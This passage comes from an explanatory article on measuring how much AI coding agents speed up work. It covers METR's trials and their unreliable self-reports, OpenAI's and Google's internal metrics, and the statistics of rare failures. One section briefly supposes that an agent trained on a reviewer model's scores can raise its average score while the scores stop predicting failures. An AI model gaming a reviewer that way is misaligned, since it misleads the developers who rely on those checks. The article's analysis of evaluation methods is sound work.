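3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Those who could mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free not to use AI at all.
4. They did the work, made any changes that reviewers asked for, and reported the time spent.

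The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting the work into more pull requests couldn't improve the result. Earlier field studies found output increases of 14% to 51%, but they measured output in lines of code, commits or pull requests.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

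Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five had contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. They cautioned that the result applied to experts working on mature projects with high standards, and that later models might speed up the same people. The tools they studied are now well over a year old, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current agents.

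The developers' mistake is more relevant today because companies still ask employees how much time AI saves them. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a late-2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost. METR's trial gives reason to doubt such figures, even when they come from experienced people.

Some self-reports are more reliable than others. METR's 19% figure also relies on times reported by developers, but they only had to say how long they had worked. To estimate the effect of AI, a developer must also guess how long the same task would have taken without it. Ralph and colleagues defend self-reports, citing evidence that people's perceived productivity agrees well with their managers' appraisals. A survey may therefore show who is struggling, or whether a team feels less productive than last month, and still be wrong about how much time a tool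 saves.

### Why the follow-up was harder to run

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both included the possibility of no effect.

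METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, so all ten would take 69 hours instead of 100, a saving of 31%. If the developer submits only the first seven to the experiment, the measured saving is 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that were submitted.

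METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

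METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data was very weak evidence of how much more. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated time savings of 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers raised the overall estimate to 20%, but its author chose assumptions to favour a large effect and did not present the figure as a best guess.

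Each alternative design METR is considering has a drawback. Giving all developers the same tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would also stop them from holding back particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part. In July, METR (2026) still said it was very difficult to run accurate experiments on how much AI speeds up researchers.

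### How AI companies measure their own speed-up

AI companies have mostly tracked usage and completed tasks to find out whether coding agents are speeding up the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that by mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean the agents produced 3.1 times as much research. The total includes any time an agent spends running overnight on a failed idea.

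Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI had much more computing power than before, so agents may not have been the cause. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures are easy to gather and hard to interpret. It suggested that the share of tasks agents complete successfully could be more useful, though harder to validate.

A model estimates that share by reviewing agents' sessions and judging whether they succeeded, leaving out uncertain cases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results from OpenAI's November update. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs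 finished models for users.

These are large gains over seven months on real work that OpenAI's researchers wanted done. But researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so the rate can change even if the agents don't. If 30% of the tasks were monitoring and 70% were the harder coding work, agents would finish about 41% overall at the rates above. If researchers learned to delegate better and the mix became 60% monitoring and 40% coding, the same agents would finish about 57%. OpenAI's time bands only partly reduce this problem, because two tasks of the same length can be very different kinds of work.

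A higher success rate also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Suppose a project takes ten days, with four spent coding and six spent waiting on computers and making decisions. Agents that halve the coding time save only two days, and even if coding were instant, the project would still take six. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

Google's experience fits this pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI produced 75% of the company's new code in April, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. Yet in October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research and development, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. That month, chief executive Sundar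 Pichai said that the share of AI-written code was no longer relevant and that Google now tracked productivity and quality, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind gave AI more credit. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements may be true, because AI could be contributing a great deal while overall progress stays on its earlier trend if each further gain takes more work than the last. AI's contribution may also have grown since the report. But Kavukcuoglu's claim is a self-report that depends on his view of what would have happened without AI, and METR's developers got that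 kind of judgement wrong.

### Delay, shared credit and rare failures

If later results matter most, developers might consider rewarding agents for them directly, but delay is one obstacle. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, a penalty for a fault that surfaced after 30 days would be for work done by a version about 144 updates old. If developers instead waited 30 days for results before each update, they could make only about 12 updates a year.

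Another problem is credit assignment, working out which action caused a result. Suppose a release contains 20 changes by several people and agents, and users can no longer log in. If only one change caused the failure, penalising all 20 would punish 19 harmless ones. Sometimes two changes work separately but fail together, so neither is the sole cause. An engineer can often trace the cause, but that takes time.

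Failures are also rare. If 5% of changes fail, there is a 66% chance that none of eight changes will, so all eight would usually earn the same reward and the agent would learn nothing from them under the standard recipe.

Because failures are rare, even a substantial increase in them is hard to detect. Suppose an update raises an agent's failure rate from 5% to 6%, a fifth more failures. A company would expect 50 failures in the 1,000 changes before the update and 60 in the 1,000 after it. But the difference between two such counts typically varies by about 10 through chance alone, so this increase would be only weak evidence that the agent had got worse.

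A standard formula gives the number of changes needed from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 changes from each version. A team that deploys ten changes every working day would need more than three years to collect that many from one version. A company that deploys 1,000 a day, split equally between the versions, would need a little over two weeks.

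The formula also assumes that changes fail independently and that people record failures consistently. If staff started recording one in six failures as ordinary bugs after the update, the 6% rate would appear as 5%, and increasing the sample size would not reveal the difference.

### Checking cheaper signals against outcomes

Outcomes are more practical for testing whether a signal that is easier to collect still predicts good work. Suppose a model reviewer scores 10,000 patches before they go into use, and 500 later fail. Of the 1,000 patches with low scores, 150 failed (15%), compared with 350 of the other 9,000 (3.9%). The reviewer's scores therefore help predict failures.

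Developers could repeat the comparison after training an agent on the reviewer's scores. If low-scoring patches now failed 6% of the time and the others 5%, the scores would barely distinguish risky patches from safe ones, even if the average score had risen. Developers can run this check without rewarding the agent for avoiding failures, and delays in learning which patches failed matter less because they use the result to evaluate the reviewer rather than to update the model.

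It also needs less data than a comparison of overall failure rates, because a useful signal should separate good patches from bad ones by a wide margin. By the same formula, about 110 patches per group are enough to detect a difference between 15% and 4%. This approach could also test whether patches that pass stricter tests, or that maintainers approve, go longer without a revert.

However, the check requires deploying some low-scoring patches, because a company that deploys only the patches its reviewer likes will never learn how the others would have performed. One solution is to release a random sample of low-scoring patches to a small share of users and undo them quickly if they fail. That is reasonable for the layout of a settings page but much less so for a login routine, where a single bad patch could let strangers into people's accounts.
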